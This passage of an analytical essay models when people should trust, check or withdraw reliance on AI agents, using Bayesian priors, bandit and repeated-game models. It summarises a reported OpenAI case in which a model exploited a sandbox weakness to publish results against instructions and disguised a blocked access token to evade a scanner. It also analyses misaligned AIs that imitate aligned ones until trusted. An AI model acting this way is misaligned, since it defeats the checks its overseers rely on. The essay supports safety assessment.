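| Classical statistics, as used by the RAND Corporation | 275 million |
| Conservative, prior confidence of 0.1 | 476 million |

Under the worst prior, a car with no fatalities either just meets the goal or is slightly more dangerous than a human driver, so the arithmetic is the same as in the two-type model. Each mile without a fatality adds the difference between the two fatality rates, about 1.08 × 10⁻⁸, to the log odds that the car meets the goal. To go from a prior of 0.9 to a cutoff of 0.95, the log odds must rise by 0.75, which takes 69 million miles. From a prior of 0.1, they must rise by 5.14, which takes 476 million miles. The gap of 407 million miles is the difference between the two priors' log odds divided by the amount added per mile.

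The classical method uses no prior, but it gives almost exactly the same result as the conservative method with a prior confidence of 0.5. An assessor who relies on the classical method therefore drives more miles than necessary if they have good grounds for confidence above 0.5, and stops too early if their confidence is lower.

The distances are very large either way. Strigini (2021) calculates that 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo (2026) reports 270 million autonomous miles, but that is its total mileage, so we can't simply treat it as a fatality-free record for one unchanging system.

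Less extreme requirements take a manageable number of tasks. Suppose an engineer wants to be 95% confident that an agent fails in fewer than 1% of tasks, and she can defend only some prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%. If that prior confidence is 90%, she needs 83 tasks without a failure. At 50% she needs 326, and at 10%, 569.

### What conservatism costs

A single failure can greatly increase the mileage required under the conservative method. To claim fewer than 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, an assessor with a prior confidence of 0.9 needs about 190 million miles without a fatality. Zhao and colleagues calculate that she needs 3.88 billion if there has been one. With a uniform prior, one fatality raises the requirement only from about 730 million miles to 1.15 billion.

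The increase is so large because a fatality changes which prior is worst. The assessor has said that the car probably meets its goal, but not by how much. Under the new worst prior, a car that meets its goal is almost perfect, with one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles. Such a car would almost certainly not have had the accident, so the accident is very strong evidence that this car missed its goal.

The method also limits what a clean record can establish. Suppose an assessor can defend only a certain level of confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. She can never conclude from a clean record that the rate is below 0.05%, because the worst prior consistent with that confidence always allows a rate of exactly 0.1%. She would need a separate reason to believe in the lower rate.

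A prior that gives a cautious estimate before any missions can give an optimistic one after a run of clean missions. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% sure that a system's chance of a mishap is 1 in 10 million per mission, and thinks that otherwise it might be 1 in 100. Her overall estimate is about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it due to the 10% doubt. If she takes the 1 in 100 literally, 500 clean missions lower the estimate to about 1 in 135,000. But that figure was only a guess at how bad the system might be. After 500 clean missions, the mishap rate that would raise her estimate most is about 1 in 500, because much higher rates would probably have produced a mishap already and much lower ones would add little risk. If she assigns her 10% doubt to that rate instead, the estimate is about 1 in 13,000, ten times higher.

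Poor records can cause a similar mistake. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. If the log counts failures without recording which kind they were, even someone who tries to use it cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. An engineer who keeps one tally of an agent's failures, from typing errors to deleted files, may have the same problem.

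The cutoff already accounts for the loss from a misaligned AI, so someone who compares it with a worst-case belief guards against that loss twice. For routine code that she can easily repair, this extra caution mainly delays her use of a helpful tool. Conservative inference makes more sense when a mistake is hard to reverse, or when she has to justify her confidence to others, such as a regulator, who may not share her prior.

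### Where a prior about an AI could come from

One obvious source for the prior is the record of the AI's predecessor. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much testing a new version of a car needs, given the old version's record. Suppose version A has driven the required 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse, B needs no testing. If she is 99% sure, B must drive about 19 million miles of its own without a fatality, and if she is 80% sure, about 170 million.

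The last figure is higher than the 69 million that A needed from scratch. The assessor was 90% confident from the start that A met its goal, whereas her only reason for confidence in B is the comparison with A. A longer record for A helps B at first, but past a certain point it hurts B. In the worst case allowed by the 20% doubt, A is nearly perfect and B is not safe enough, and a very long clean record for A makes that combination more likely.

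The prior can also come from the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has worked in all n of its past uses, and the assessor started with a uniform prior on its success rate, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That chance is 0.86 after five good models out of five and 0.92 after ten out of ten. Reaching 0.99 would take 98 good models, each watched long enough for someone to know that it was aligned. On this view, a good record can usefully raise the prior but can rarely replace evidence about the model itself.

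Theoretical arguments about which goals training tends to produce can also shape the prior. These arguments are hard to quantify, but even a modest change in the prior can matter. The forum author who lowered an estimate of scheming from 25% to 15% raised the log odds against scheming by 0.64. That has the same effect as about half a good result when the success rates are 0.9 and 0.3, and 11 good results when they are 0.9 and 0.85.

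A developer can sometimes create grounds for a strong prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on a simple safety system that can stop the car and doesn't use machine learning, so that engineers can verify it by established methods. An assessor can then base the prior on the share of similar systems, verified in the same way, that turned out to have no dangerous faults. For an AI agent, the counterpart might be a permission system that blocks certain actions. It would justify confidence that those actions won't happen, but not that the agent is aligned.

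### Why informed people differ

Two people can know the same facts and still have different priors, because they disagree about which past cases are relevant. Littlewood and Strigini warn that reasoning from earlier products can go wrong because the sample is too small or because the new product doesn't belong with the old ones. They add that software engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two products are. The same difficulty arises when a new AI model has more tools or a different kind of training.

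Suppose two engineers both know that a developer's last ten models were aligned. The first regards the new model as the eleventh of its kind and starts with a 0.92 probability that it is aligned. The second thinks there is an even chance that the model is something new, in which case she would put the probability at only 0.2, so she starts at about 0.56. Their log odds differ by 2.16. With strong evidence, the second engineer needs about two more good results than the first before she starts relying on the model. If aligned models succeed at a rate of 0.9 and misaligned ones at 0.85, she needs 38 more.

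If the evidence is strong, people who disagree about the prior have little reason to argue about who is right, because a few more rounds of checking take less effort than the argument. If the evidence is weak, they will probably learn more by discussing what makes the new model different than by watching it succeed another dozen times.

People with different priors could also agree to start by using the system on a small scale, since the sceptic would risk little and the optimist would still get to use it. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose such a staged roll-out in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, where safe operation on a limited scale supports confidence in operating on a larger one.

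### Priors of 0 and 1

No amount of evidence can change a prior of 0 or 1. A person with a prior of 0 has odds of 0, which stay at 0 when multiplied by 3 after each good result, so they never rely on the AI, however well it does. A person with a prior of 1 has infinite odds, which stay infinite when divided by 7 after each failure, so they rely on the AI from the start and never stop.

If a person starts with even a very small doubt, such as a prior of 0.999999, seven failures in a row lower belief to 0.55, below the cutoff of 0.75 that applies when checking costs 0.5. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) uses the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima to show how badly wrong a pre-operation safety assessment can be, even after a thorough and costly process.

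People can assign a prior of 0 without noticing, even though few would claim to be certain that an AI is aligned. The two-type model assigns a prior of 0 to every kind of AI it leaves out, including one that does good work only while someone is checking it. If a person gives such an AI a prior of 2% and splits the rest equally between the two usual types, her belief in alignment levels off at about 0.96, so with a cutoff of 0.99 she never stops checking. If she had left that type out, she would have reached the cutoff after five good results.

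## What the human can observe before and after relying

So far, the person in the running example has seen every result, whatever she chose to do. In practice, what she sees depends on how she treats the AI. She can't learn how an agent would have done if she never gives it a task, and she may not learn how it did if she doesn't look at its work.

### How a belief gets stuck

Suppose a company can judge an AI negotiator only by letting it negotiate, and can't check a deal before it takes effect. The manager must either rely on the AI or not use it, and her cutoff for relying on it is a 0.4 probability that it is aligned. If she puts that probability at 0.3, she doesn't use the AI, so she sees no results, her belief stays at 0.3, and she never uses it, even if it is aligned.

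A manager who starts at 0.5 can end up in the same position through bad luck. A bad result in the first round lowers her belief to 0.125, and she never tries the AI again. At the running example's success rates, she eventually gives up on about 22% of aligned AIs, mostly in the first two rounds. If she could still see results after giving up, an aligned AI's later successes would bring her belief back above the cutoff.

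An engineer may see the quality of an AI's work only when she checks it. If each check has a cost of 0.5, she checks while her belief that the AI is aligned is between 0.167 and 0.75. Starting from a belief of 0.5, she checks only once. A good result raises her belief to 0.75 and she starts relying on the AI, while a bad result lowers it to 0.125 and she stops using it. Either way, she sees no further results, so her decision is permanent. She relies on 30% of misaligned AIs and rejects 10% of aligned ones.

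Low belief can therefore be permanent if a person learns about the AI system only by delegating to it, and so can high belief if they learn only by checking its work. Most real work falls between these cases. For example, an engineer who reads an agent's code only when something breaks will still find out about crashes but may miss a security hole.

### The value of a trial

Someone who learns by delegating should sometimes try an AI even though she expects to lose by it at first, because what she learns can help her later. Suppose that one trial reveals the AI's type and that N more rounds follow. If the AI is aligned, she gains G in the trial and in each later round. If it is misaligned, she loses L once and stops using it. On average, the trial is worth

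p(N + 1)G − (1 − p)L

so she breaks even at

p = L/(L + (N + 1)G)

With a gain of 3 and a loss of 2, this is 2/(5 + 3N).

| Rounds after the trial | Cutoff with a loss of 2 | Cutoff with a loss of 297 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.057 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.495 |

For example, if the belief is 0.1, the possible loss is 2, and ten rounds follow, the trial loses an average of 1.5, but the later rounds gain an average of 3.

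Real trials are less informative, because either type of AI can produce a good or a bad result. If the person in the running example had to decide after a single result whether to use the AI for all ten remaining rounds, the cutoff for the trial would be 0.21 instead of 0.057. Being able to stop later would lower that cutoff somewhat.

For someone who learns only by checking, future rounds have the opposite effect on the reliance cutoff. If one check reveals the type, it costs c, whereas relying without a check risks a loss of L in this round and in each of the N rounds that follow. She should therefore rely on the AI without a check only when her belief is at least

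1 − c/((N + 1)L)

With c = 0.5, L = 2 and ten rounds to follow, this cutoff is 0.977, compared with 0.75 when no rounds follow. The belief at which checking becomes better than not using the AI falls from 0.167 to 0.015. A person who ignores what she could learn from checking will therefore stop checking too soon, whether she is inclined to trust the AI or to reject it. The cutoff of 0.75 is right if she sees every result whether or not she checks, or if the work is about to end.

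### Bandit models

Economists study this trade-off with bandit models, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A player repeatedly chooses between a safe arm, which pays a known amount, and a risky arm of unknown quality. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses the case in which a good risky arm pays out at random times and a bad one never does. The first payout reveals that the arm is good. Until then, the player's belief that it is good falls steadily as they play it.

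The working version of the paper, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2004), gives the cutoffs. If the safe arm pays s and a good risky arm pays g on average, a player who considers only the immediate payoff leaves the risky arm at a belief of s/g. The best rule for a player on her own has a lower cutoff:

μs/((μ + 1)(g − s) + μs)

Here μ is the rate at which the player discounts the future, divided by the rate at which a good arm pays out. Adding 2 to every payoff in the running example gives s = 2 and g = 5, and the cutoff becomes 2/(5 + 3/μ). This is the formula for the trial, with 1/μ in place of N. Roughly, 1/μ is the number of payouts a good arm delivers within the player's planning horizon. With ten such payouts, the cutoff is 0.057, as before.

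Even under the best rule, a player sometimes abandons a good arm, because she switches permanently to the safe arm once her belief falls to the cutoff. With these numbers and a prior of 0.5, she abandons a good arm about 6% of the time. A player who considered only the immediate payoff would stop at a belief of 0.4 and abandon a good arm 67% of the time.

The paper is mainly about several players who can see each other's results, so each would like the others to do the experimenting. Ten cooperating players would keep trying the risky arm until their belief fell to about 0.007. In the equilibrium where they all behave alike, they stop at 0.057, as a single player would, and they also experiment too slowly before that. Ten departments of a company would have the same problem if each waited for another to try out an AI agent.

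Keller and colleagues also prove that there is no equilibrium in which every player follows a simple cutoff. With two players, one experiments while the other waits over some range of beliefs, and they must swap roles at least once within that range. The player who waits is better off, which makes her willing to experiment at beliefs where the other would rather stop and watch. A trust threshold therefore describes a person who learns alone better than it describes a member of a group that shares its results.

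### Harm that can't be undone

The argument for trying an AI assumes that the person can recover from a bad trial. In the bandit model, a player who tries a bad arm loses only the reward the safe arm would have given. An AI agent with broad access could delete a database or leak customers' records in its first hour, and discovering that the agent is misaligned would not undo the damage.

With a loss of 297, the cutoff falls to 0.5 when there are 98 later rounds. If the possible loss exceeds everything the AI could earn during and after the trial, the cutoff is above 0.5 no matter how much the person learns from the trial. As the loss grows, the cutoff approaches 1.

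A better approach is to limit the damage the AI can do during the trial. If a misaligned AI could do only 2 units of damage in a restricted environment, running the trial is worthwhile at a belief of about 0.06 that the AI is aligned, even if the trial produces nothing useful and a misaligned AI would cause a loss of 297 in later use. The person risks the larger loss only after learning that the AI is aligned. This works only if the AI behaves in the restricted environment as it would with full access, because a misaligned AI that waits until people trust it before doing damage would pass the trial.

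### Spot checks and the partner that defects once trusted

A person who has started to rely on an AI can keep checking some of its work at random. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, analyse such a strategy in a repeated game. In each round, the user and an artificial agent each cooperate or defect. An online sales agent might defect by pushing an overpriced product, and a customer might defect by refusing to deal with the agent. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1.

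A player using trust-based cooperation starts by cooperating, then copies her partner's previous move. She checks that move in every round, which lowers her payoff. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set threshold, she cooperates in each round and checks with probability q. (Han and colleagues call this probability p, but here p stands for belief.) If she finds a defection, she goes back to copying the partner and checking every round. A player using trust-based defection cooperates until reaching the same threshold, then defects in every round.

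Let r be the number of rounds, θ the threshold and ε the cost of a check. Trust begins after θ rounds, and the number of rounds for which the partner can then exploit it is on average

E = (1 − (1 − q)^(r − θ))/q

which is close to 1/q if the interaction is long. With the payoffs above, the average payoffs per round are

truster: [θ(1 − ε) − E − ε(r − θ − E)]/r

exploiter: [θ(1 − ε) + 2E]/r

The standard settings are 50 rounds, a threshold of 3, a checking probability of 0.25 and a checking cost of 0.25. The truster earns 0.75 in each of the first three rounds, for a total of 2.25. She then takes four rounds, on average, to discover the defection, and loses 1 in each. In the remaining 43 rounds, both sides defect and she still pays a total of 10.75 for checks. Her total is −12.5, or −0.25 per round, while the exploiter earns 10.25, or about 0.21 per round.

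Most of the truster's loss comes after the discovery, because the strategy requires her to keep checking a partner that will never cooperate again. Someone who stopped using the AI at that point would lose 1.75 in total instead of 12.5.

The choice of q matters much more against an exploiter than with an honest partner:

| Probability of a check | Rounds of exploitation | Payoff per round with an honest partner | Payoff per round with an exploiter |
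|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.21 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.87 | −0.22 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.93 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.96 | −0.34 |
| 0.04 | 21.3 | 0.98 | −0.51 |

Over 50 rounds, checking a quarter of the time instead of every time gains about 8.8 with an honest partner and loses 2.25 with an exploiter. By the break-even formula, checking less is worthwhile if the partner is honest with probability at least 2.25/(8.8 + 2.25), or about 0.2. Reducing the checking probability further, from 0.25 to 0.04, gains only 0.05 per round with an honest partner and loses 0.26 with an exploiter.

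A higher threshold does much less to limit the exploitation. If the truster waits for 10 cooperative rounds instead of 3, the exploiter starts defecting in round 11 instead of round 4, but the defection still lasts about four rounds. Her average payoff against the exploiter improves to −0.11 because of the seven extra rounds of cooperation. With an honest partner, the extra checking lowers her payoff from 0.93 to 0.90.

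In the static model, spot checks were never better than both checking everything and checking nothing. They are useful here because the partner's behaviour can change after she has started to trust it, and a discovery protects her in every later round. Suppose there is a probability h that an AI will start to misbehave at some point in the next N rounds, and that it then causes a loss of L in each round until a check exposes it. The checks cost about qcN, and the expected loss is about hL/q. The total is smallest at

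q = √(hL/(cN))

If there is a 1% chance of misbehaviour over 100 rounds and each check lowers the human's payoff by 0.5, she should check about one round in 50 if the loss is 2 and about one in four if it is 297.

### Which strategies spread

Han and colleagues modelled a population of 100 agents, who tend to copy those earning more than they do, to see when trust would survive competition. They calculated what share of the time the population would use each of five strategies. Three of these were always cooperating, always defecting, and tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, and checking that move reduces its earnings in every round.

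Trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when each check reduced a player's payoff by between 0 and about 0.3. Tit-for-tat also did well when checks didn't reduce payoffs, but it declined quickly as the reduction grew. When the reduction was large, the population mostly defected, though it still cooperated more than it would have without the two trust-based strategies.

Han and colleagues also varied the stakes by multiplying all the payoffs except the cost of checking. In interactions of about 20 rounds, trust-based cooperation was most successful at medium stakes. At a tenth of the normal stakes, checks cost too much compared with what cooperation could earn. At 1,000 times the normal stakes, trust-based defection dominated because the remaining rounds could not make up for the benefit of one betrayal. Longer interactions made trust viable over a wider range of stakes.

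These patterns also appeared with thresholds of 5 and 10. However, the truster in this model doesn't adjust her threshold or her spot checks to the stakes, as a person using the break-even formula would, so trust fails at high stakes partly because she doesn't adapt. The model also puts trust at a disadvantage by assuming that the exploiter knows exactly when the truster will relax. Han and colleagues suggest that people avoid revealing their thresholds.

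They also found that checking too rarely let exploiters continue for longer, so trust-based cooperation did best at an intermediate rate of checking. When checks took little effort but trusters rarely made them, adding the two trust-based strategies reduced cooperation in the population.

### Mistakes by honest partners

In the 2025 extension by Perret and colleagues, an agent that intends to cooperate sometimes defects by mistake. When two tit-for-tat players meet, one mistake sets off a chain of retaliation. A truster overlooks any mistake in a round she doesn't check. In the game described above, the trust-based strategies increased cooperation most when agents made mistakes in about 2–3% of their moves.

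They also helped in coordination games, where neither player gains by defecting on a cooperative partner, but only when mistakes were possible. Reducing the chance of a check from 0.25 to 0.04 increased cooperation in games with less conflict between the players but decreased it in the original game. The right amount of spot-checking therefore depends on how much the partner could gain by betraying the truster.

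A person who never forgives mistakes will eventually abandon even an aligned AI, though. An aligned AI in the running example fails one time in ten. If a person checks a quarter of its work and permanently stops trusting it at the first failure she finds, this will happen after 40 rounds on average. Perret and colleagues acknowledge that lost trust can't return in their model. They expect that rebuilding trust could increase cooperation in the long run but also attract new exploiters, although an exploiter would have to cooperate for a long time before each new betrayal.

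### Users and developers

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who can both gain and lose trust. It has a population of users and a population of developers, who each supply either safe or unsafe AI. Safe AI costs developers more, but regulators penalize them when people use unsafe AI. After a run of good experiences, trusting users check only occasionally. If they find a problem, they return to full checking and can later regain their trust. Other users stop using the AI after a run of bad experiences but still check it occasionally, and try it again if it has improved. These checks keep their distrust from becoming permanent, as it does for the manager who can learn only by delegating.

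Three outcomes can persist in the long run:

| Outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Developers supply unsafe AI and nobody adopts it | Unsafe AI harms its users |
| Developers supply unsafe AI and everyone adopts it | Unsafe AI still benefits its users, and the penalty is below the cost of safety |
| Developers supply safe AI and everyone adopts it | The penalty is above the cost of safety |

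The first and last outcomes can be stable under the same conditions, and the starting point then determines which one the population reaches. Once everyone has adopted safe AI, users in this model no longer check at all, and the penalty alone keeps developers from cutting corners. The users' strategies also affect which outcome the population reaches and how quickly.

Checking an AI system can partly make up for weak regulation if it costs users little. In one set of simulations, making AI safe cost developers 0.5, the penalty for unsafe AI was only 0.1, and users gained 4 from safe AI. When checking cost little, wary users became common and developers converged on safe AI. At a checking cost of 0.5, the population cycled. Users stopped checking once the AI was safe, developers then switched to unsafe AI, and wary users returned. At a cost of 1, users first adopted the AI without checking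 it, then abandoned it when developers exploited them.

Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learn by trial and error instead of copying others. These populations tolerated higher checking costs. At a cost of 1, a minority of users who trusted but still made spot checks was enough to keep most developers behaving safely, but safety collapsed at a cost of 2.

The developers in this model choose between safe and unsafe AI once for each interaction, so no developer behaves well until users trust it and then changes. The model shows how costly checking can shift a market towards unsafe AI, but it doesn't test users against the exploiter that Han and colleagues describe.

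### Withdrawing trust and restoring it

If a person uses the same cutoff to start and stop relying on an AI system, a few ordinary failures can make her switch back and forth. In the earlier record with a failure in round 3, the person with a cutoff of 0.9 switched three times in five rounds. Each switch may take work, as when a company has to reassign reviewers or change an agent's permissions.

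A lower cutoff for withdrawing avoids this. Suppose she starts relying at 0.9 but withdraws only below 0.5. The failure in round 3 lowers her belief to 0.56, so she keeps relying on the system, and neither of the later switches happens. A second failure in a row would lower it to 0.16, and she would withdraw. A thermostat avoids constant switching in the same way, by turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

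The right gap depends on how much each switch lowers her payoff. Suppose a check lowers it by 0.5, and the reliance cutoff would be 0.75 if switching didn't lower it at all. At a belief of 0.56, relying yields about 0.375 less per round than checking. But the next result has a 64% chance of being good, which would bring her belief back above 0.75. Relying for one more round therefore gives her a 64% chance of avoiding two switches, one to checking and one back. This is worthwhile if each switch lowers her payoff by more than about 0.3, a little over half as much as a check does.

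The gap also gives a misaligned AI more time. If the human's belief in such an AI has reached 0.9 and she sees every result, it takes about 3.3 results on average for her belief to fall below 0.5, compared with about 1.6 for it to fall below 0.9. If she checks only a quarter of the AI's work, these waits become about 13 and 6 rounds, so someone who relies on spot checks should leave a smaller gap or check more often after the first failure.

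If she goes back to checking after withdrawing, she keeps seeing results and an aligned AI can regain her trust. If she stops using the AI altogether, she needs some other source of evidence.

### A pause and a partial return at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a withdrawal of this kind. The company had given some staff limited, monitored access to a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. It paused the model's internal use after observing unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

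In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was instructed to post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block such access, and then submitted its result publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them when needed.

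These cases show that a clean record can be misleading when somebody checks each action separately. Many of the steps looked acceptable on their own but led to harm. The harm also depended on persistence over long tasks, so a record from shorter tasks gave little evidence about it.

While the model was out of use, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have tried to stop every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran.

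OpenAI restored limited access and several weeks later reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the first version cautious, and it then adjusted the system to interrupt people less often.

OpenAI doesn't give a probability that the model was safe or a cutoff for restoring access. Under the threshold model, though, restoring access could make sense for two reasons. Better training and test results could raise belief that the model is safe. A monitor could also lower the cutoff by reducing the possible loss, so staff could reasonably use a model they trusted no more than before. For example, if a monitor stopped nine-tenths of the damage from a misaligned AI, a loss of 297 would fall to about 30, and the cutoff without checking would fall from 0.99 to 0.91.

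The replays provide limited evidence because there were few of them and, as OpenAI notes, the model would not necessarily attempt the same misbehaviour each time. They also tested the safeguards on kinds of failure that the company already knew about. The weeks of use since then provide broader evidence, but only about behaviour that the monitor or the staff could detect.

### Adjusting authority gradually

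OpenAI moved from limited access to none and back again. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a policy that can instead move authority up and down in smaller steps. It combines the AI's recommendation with one from an established process:

decision = α × AI's recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The policy updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the weight α, between 0 and 1, that maximizes expected payoff over time minus penalties for risk, for intervening and for departing from the reference process.

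One of the penalties grows with what Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk, the product of how uncertain the beliefs are, how suddenly they have just changed, and how large the expected loss is. Dixon proves that, under certain conditions, a rise in Belief-at-Risk never increases the AI's weight. The AI's stated confidence makes no difference unless it changes something else, such as the beliefs or the recommendation.

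In the running example, Belief-at-Risk is about 0.09 at a steady belief of 0.9. A single failure lowers the belief to 0.56 and raises Belief-at-Risk to about 1.2, so authority would probably fall quickly. But the measure can mislead, because it is also low when the person is nearly certain that the AI is misaligned. At a steady belief of 0.01, it is only 0.16, compared with 1 at a belief of 0.5, so the policy has to depend on its other terms to keep the weight low.

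Even with a gradual weight, the person starts to use the AI's advice only above a cutoff belief. With the payoffs in the running example, relying is worth 5p − 2 on average, so without any penalties the best weight jumps from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.4. Dixon makes the penalty for departing from the reference process grow with the square of the weight, which favours intermediate values. If that penalty were 1.25α², the best weight would still be 0 up to a belief of 0.4, but would then rise steadily to 0.5 at a belief of 0.65 and to 1 at 0.9.

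Dixon tested the policy on simulated investment decisions, with 500 runs for each kind of AI. The average annual returns were:

| Kind of AI | Reference process | AI alone | Dixon's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy avoided nearly all the damage from the fragile AI, but it gained only about a third of the benefit the perfect one could have added. The missed benefit comes from being cautious when nobody knows in advance which kind of AI they have.

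In a separate comparison with five simpler rules, Dixon's policy ranked first overall. It scored best on a measure that counts governance risk, switching and intervention as well as returns, which is close to what the policy is designed to maximise. On risk-adjusted returns, it only tied for first with a rule based on a confidence threshold. A rule that quickly falls back on the reference process did slightly better when the AI was always poor. Dixon tested the policy only in simulations and on past market data with stored AI outputs, not on an AI in continuous use.

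Investment is also an unusually easy case. An investor can average two portfolios, but an engineer can't expect half of a code change to work, so she still needs a cutoff. And an investor can compare an AI's recommendation with what the market later did, even if she gave the recommendation no weight. Elsewhere, a company can get similar evidence by running an AI alongside its existing process without acting on the output. This costs more than leaving the AI off, but it lets people who don't yet trust the AI keep learning about it.

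## When the AI gains from being trusted

Running an AI alongside an existing process is informative only if the AI would behave the same way once people acted on its output. An AI that gains from being trusted has a reason to behave better before people trust it than afterwards.

### Imitation and the frozen belief

Suppose that a misaligned AI behaves exactly like an aligned one until the person starts to rely on it, and that before that point both give good results 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1 for a good result and 0.1/0.1 = 1 for a bad one, so neither changes the odds that the AI is aligned. Someone who starts with a belief of 0.5 that it is aligned still has that belief after a thousand results.

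Whether she relies on the AI then depends only on her prior. She relies on it from round 0 if her cutoff is 0.4, but never does if her cutoff is 0.75, however well the AI behaves and even if it is aligned.

This is how a person should reason if she knows that a misaligned AI would imitate an aligned one. If she instead expects a misaligned AI to succeed 30% of the time, she reaches a cutoff of 0.99 in six or seven rounds on average, whichever type she is dealing with. Her belief should still be 0.5 at that point. If she chose 0.99 because relying on an aligned AI gains her 3 and relying on a misaligned one loses her 297, she now loses 147 per round on average by relying. She could misjudge a likelihood in the same way with an AI that had no strategy, but here a misaligned AI benefits from her mistake.

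Imitation does benefit her while it lasts. Checking a misaligned AI's work used to pay −c, because the work was bad and she threw it out. An imitator does good work for as long as she checks, so checking pays G − c with either type. Relying pays pG − (1 − p)L, as before, and it is better than checking only when her belief is above

1 − c/(G + L)

With a gain of 3, a loss of 2 and a check that costs 0.5, this cutoff is 0.9 instead of 0.75. At a belief of 0.5, she should keep checking indefinitely, which earns her 2.5 per round from either type, while relying would earn her 0.5. Her checks no longer teach her anything about the AI's type, but they give a misaligned AI a reason to keep doing good work. (If the AI worked out that she would never stop checking, it would have nothing to gain from imitation. It might then stop, and its bad results would reveal its type.)

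### Separating and pooling

Game theorists call this pattern pooling, because both types behave the same way and an observer keeps her prior belief about which type she faces. They call it separating when the types behave differently enough for her to tell them apart.

*AI Alignment as a Game* assigns payoffs to both the human and the AI. An aligned AI gets 3 if the human trusts it and 1 if she doesn't, while a misaligned AI gets 4 if trusted and 0 if not. The AI first claims to have high or low capability. Making a claim doesn't reduce the AI's payoff, so if one of the claims would win the human's trust, a misaligned AI would make it too and get 4. The claim therefore can't separate aligned AIs from misaligned ones.

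A costly signal might help a person tell an aligned AI from a misaligned one. With these payoffs, trust is worth 2 to an aligned AI and 4 to a misaligned one, so sending the signal must lower an aligned AI's payoff by no more than 2 and a misaligned AI's by at least 4. A signal that lowers both payoffs equally fails, because any loss large enough to deter the misaligned AI also deters the aligned one. The concern in the chapter is that a capable misaligned AI may be able to look aligned while giving up almost nothing.

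A long relationship makes it easier to separate aligned from misaligned AIs if the human discovers betrayal quickly. Suppose the human will trust the AI for ten rounds, but a misaligned AI gains 4 only once before she finds out and stops trusting it. An aligned AI then gains 20 in total from being trusted, and a misaligned one gains 4. Any signal that reduces the sender's payoff by between 4 and 20 separates them, even if the reduction is the same for both.

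A check can also separate the types if the misaligned AI didn't foresee it. If the AI imitates an aligned one only when it expects to be checked, a good result has the old likelihood ratio of 3 on an unexpected check and a ratio of 1 on an expected one. Five good results from checks the AI truly didn't expect would raise a belief of 0.5 above 0.99. Unexpected checks aren't enough if the AI always behaves well until it gains access to something valuable. One of the chapter's exercises adds an occasional audit that reveals the true quality of the AI's action. This would catch an AI whose work only looks good, but not one that does good work while it waits for that access.

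### Starting small

Economists studied this kind of waiting long before anyone applied it to AI. People often act early in a relationship to get a reputation for being tough or kind, yet in some standard models with a fixed number of rounds, nobody did. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) added a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs, which was enough to make a reputation worth building. A player could then gain by acting like someone with different payoffs.

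Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, applied similar reasoning to a person who must decide whether to trust someone with uncertain motives. In his models, only actions can show that someone is reliable, so people gain credibility by repeatedly giving accurate information or doing useful work. He also describes when they benefit from exploiting that credibility. In one model, a lender doesn't know whether the borrower is a friend or an enemy, and makes larger loans as the relationship goes on.

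Small stakes don't change the break-even cutoff for a single round, because the gain and the loss shrink together. Starting with small stakes helps because a bad partner who betrays early does little damage, while a good partner remains when the stakes are high. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* shows that two good partners can build a cooperative relationship this way, however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

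However, a bad partner can anticipate the larger stakes. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) analyses this problem with a manager who sets the stakes in each round and a worker who then cooperates or betrays. Cooperation gives each of them an amount equal to the stakes. Betrayal gives the worker x times the stakes, harms the manager, and ends the relationship. Only the worker knows x, the number of rounds of cooperation that one betrayal is worth to him.

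In the numerical example, each round counts for about 90% as much as the one before, so cooperating forever at constant stakes is worth about 10.5 rounds. A worker whose x is below that is good, because he would never betray at constant stakes. The worker has a 38% chance of being good. For bad workers, x is spread evenly between about 11.5 and 30.

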